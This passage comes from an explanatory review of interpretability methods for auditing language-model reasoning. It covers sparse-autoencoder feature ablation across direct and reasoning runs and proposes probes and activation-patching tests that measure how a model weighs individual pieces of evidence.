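Using a direction averaged over all the questions in a task did not improve accuracy, which was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The researchers also trained a program to predict the right direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. The activations can be steered to a correct answer, but nobody has shown how to find the right direction without already having that answer.

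### Deleting features that two runs share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's activations when it answers directly with its activations when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers identified the features active in both runs at the point where the model gives its answer, removed them from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

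$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removal})$$

They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using only cases in which both runs gave the same answer. The two runs generally shared many features, but overlap was a poor predictor of the effect of removing them. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average drop in probability. An auditor who measured only overlap would therefore learn little about which features affected the answer.

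Removing an equal number of features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when their combined size matched that of the shared features. But removing the strongest features in the direct run, whether shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The shared set may therefore consist largely of strong features that any answer needs.

Because both runs end in the same answer, features that represent the chosen option, or that prepare the model to write an option letter, would be active in both. Deleting these would lower the probability of the answer, but an auditor would learn nothing about the reasoning from that. The test also doesn't predict which answer the model should change to, so a large drop shows that the model needs the features but not what they contribute. An auditor would learn more by replacing a feature with its counterpart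 from a run that ends in a different answer.

### Measuring the contribution of a single cue

Most of these probes predict a choice, a yes-or-no answer or whether a trace will be correct. A probe that detects "leaking" can't distinguish a model that combined three cues from one that used only the pressure gauge. Guiomar and colleagues' probes in the four-button game also predicted the chosen button, and Li and colleagues' coin vector changed an overall prediction rather than the weight given to one toss.

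The closest work so far is by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who changed a flight assistant's internal estimate of a user's preference and saw its recommendations change as predicted. Because the assistant builds that estimate from several choices, the experiment did not isolate what one piece of evidence contributed. Editing the estimate in a single place had no effect, so a probe on a single token could also miss most of the information a model has drawn from a cue.

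A probe for evidence weights would have to recover a number for each cue. If the model weighs the evidence about the pipe correctly, the probe should give +7.8 decibans for the gauge, +3.0 for the log entry and −3.0 for the dry ground. These weights should stay the same when the prior changes.

The probe must also measure the weight the model actually uses, even when that weight is wrong. If the prompt says that the clerk copied the gauge, the correct weight for the log entry is zero, but a model that counts the gauge reading twice still gives the entry a weight of 3.0. A useful probe would output 3.0 for that model and zero for one that ignores the copy. A probe that output zero for both might only have detected the word "copied". Training labels should therefore come from the model's behaviour, such as how far its answer moves when a researcher deletes the log entry, and not from the ratios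 printed in the prompt. A text-only control would have to predict the same weights from the prompt and the reasoning.

Patching could then test whether the model uses the decoded weight. The researcher would take activations from a second run in which the log entry has a ratio of 4 and the prior is only 5%. With the other cues unchanged, the correct answer in that run is 39%. If the researcher copies only the activations for the log entry into the original run, where the prior is 20%, the possible results separate clearly:

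| What the copied activations carry | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 60% |
| The weight of the log entry | 75% |
| The second run's overall belief | 39% |

Another patch could halve the gauge's ratio from 6 to 3, which should give 43% on its own. Combined with the patch to the log entry, it should bring the answer back to 60%, because the two changes cancel on the log-odds scale. This result would be expected if the model adds up separate weights, but not if it had stored only a verdict. The test requires access to the activations, so outside auditors could try it on open-weight models but would need the developer's help with most commercial ones.
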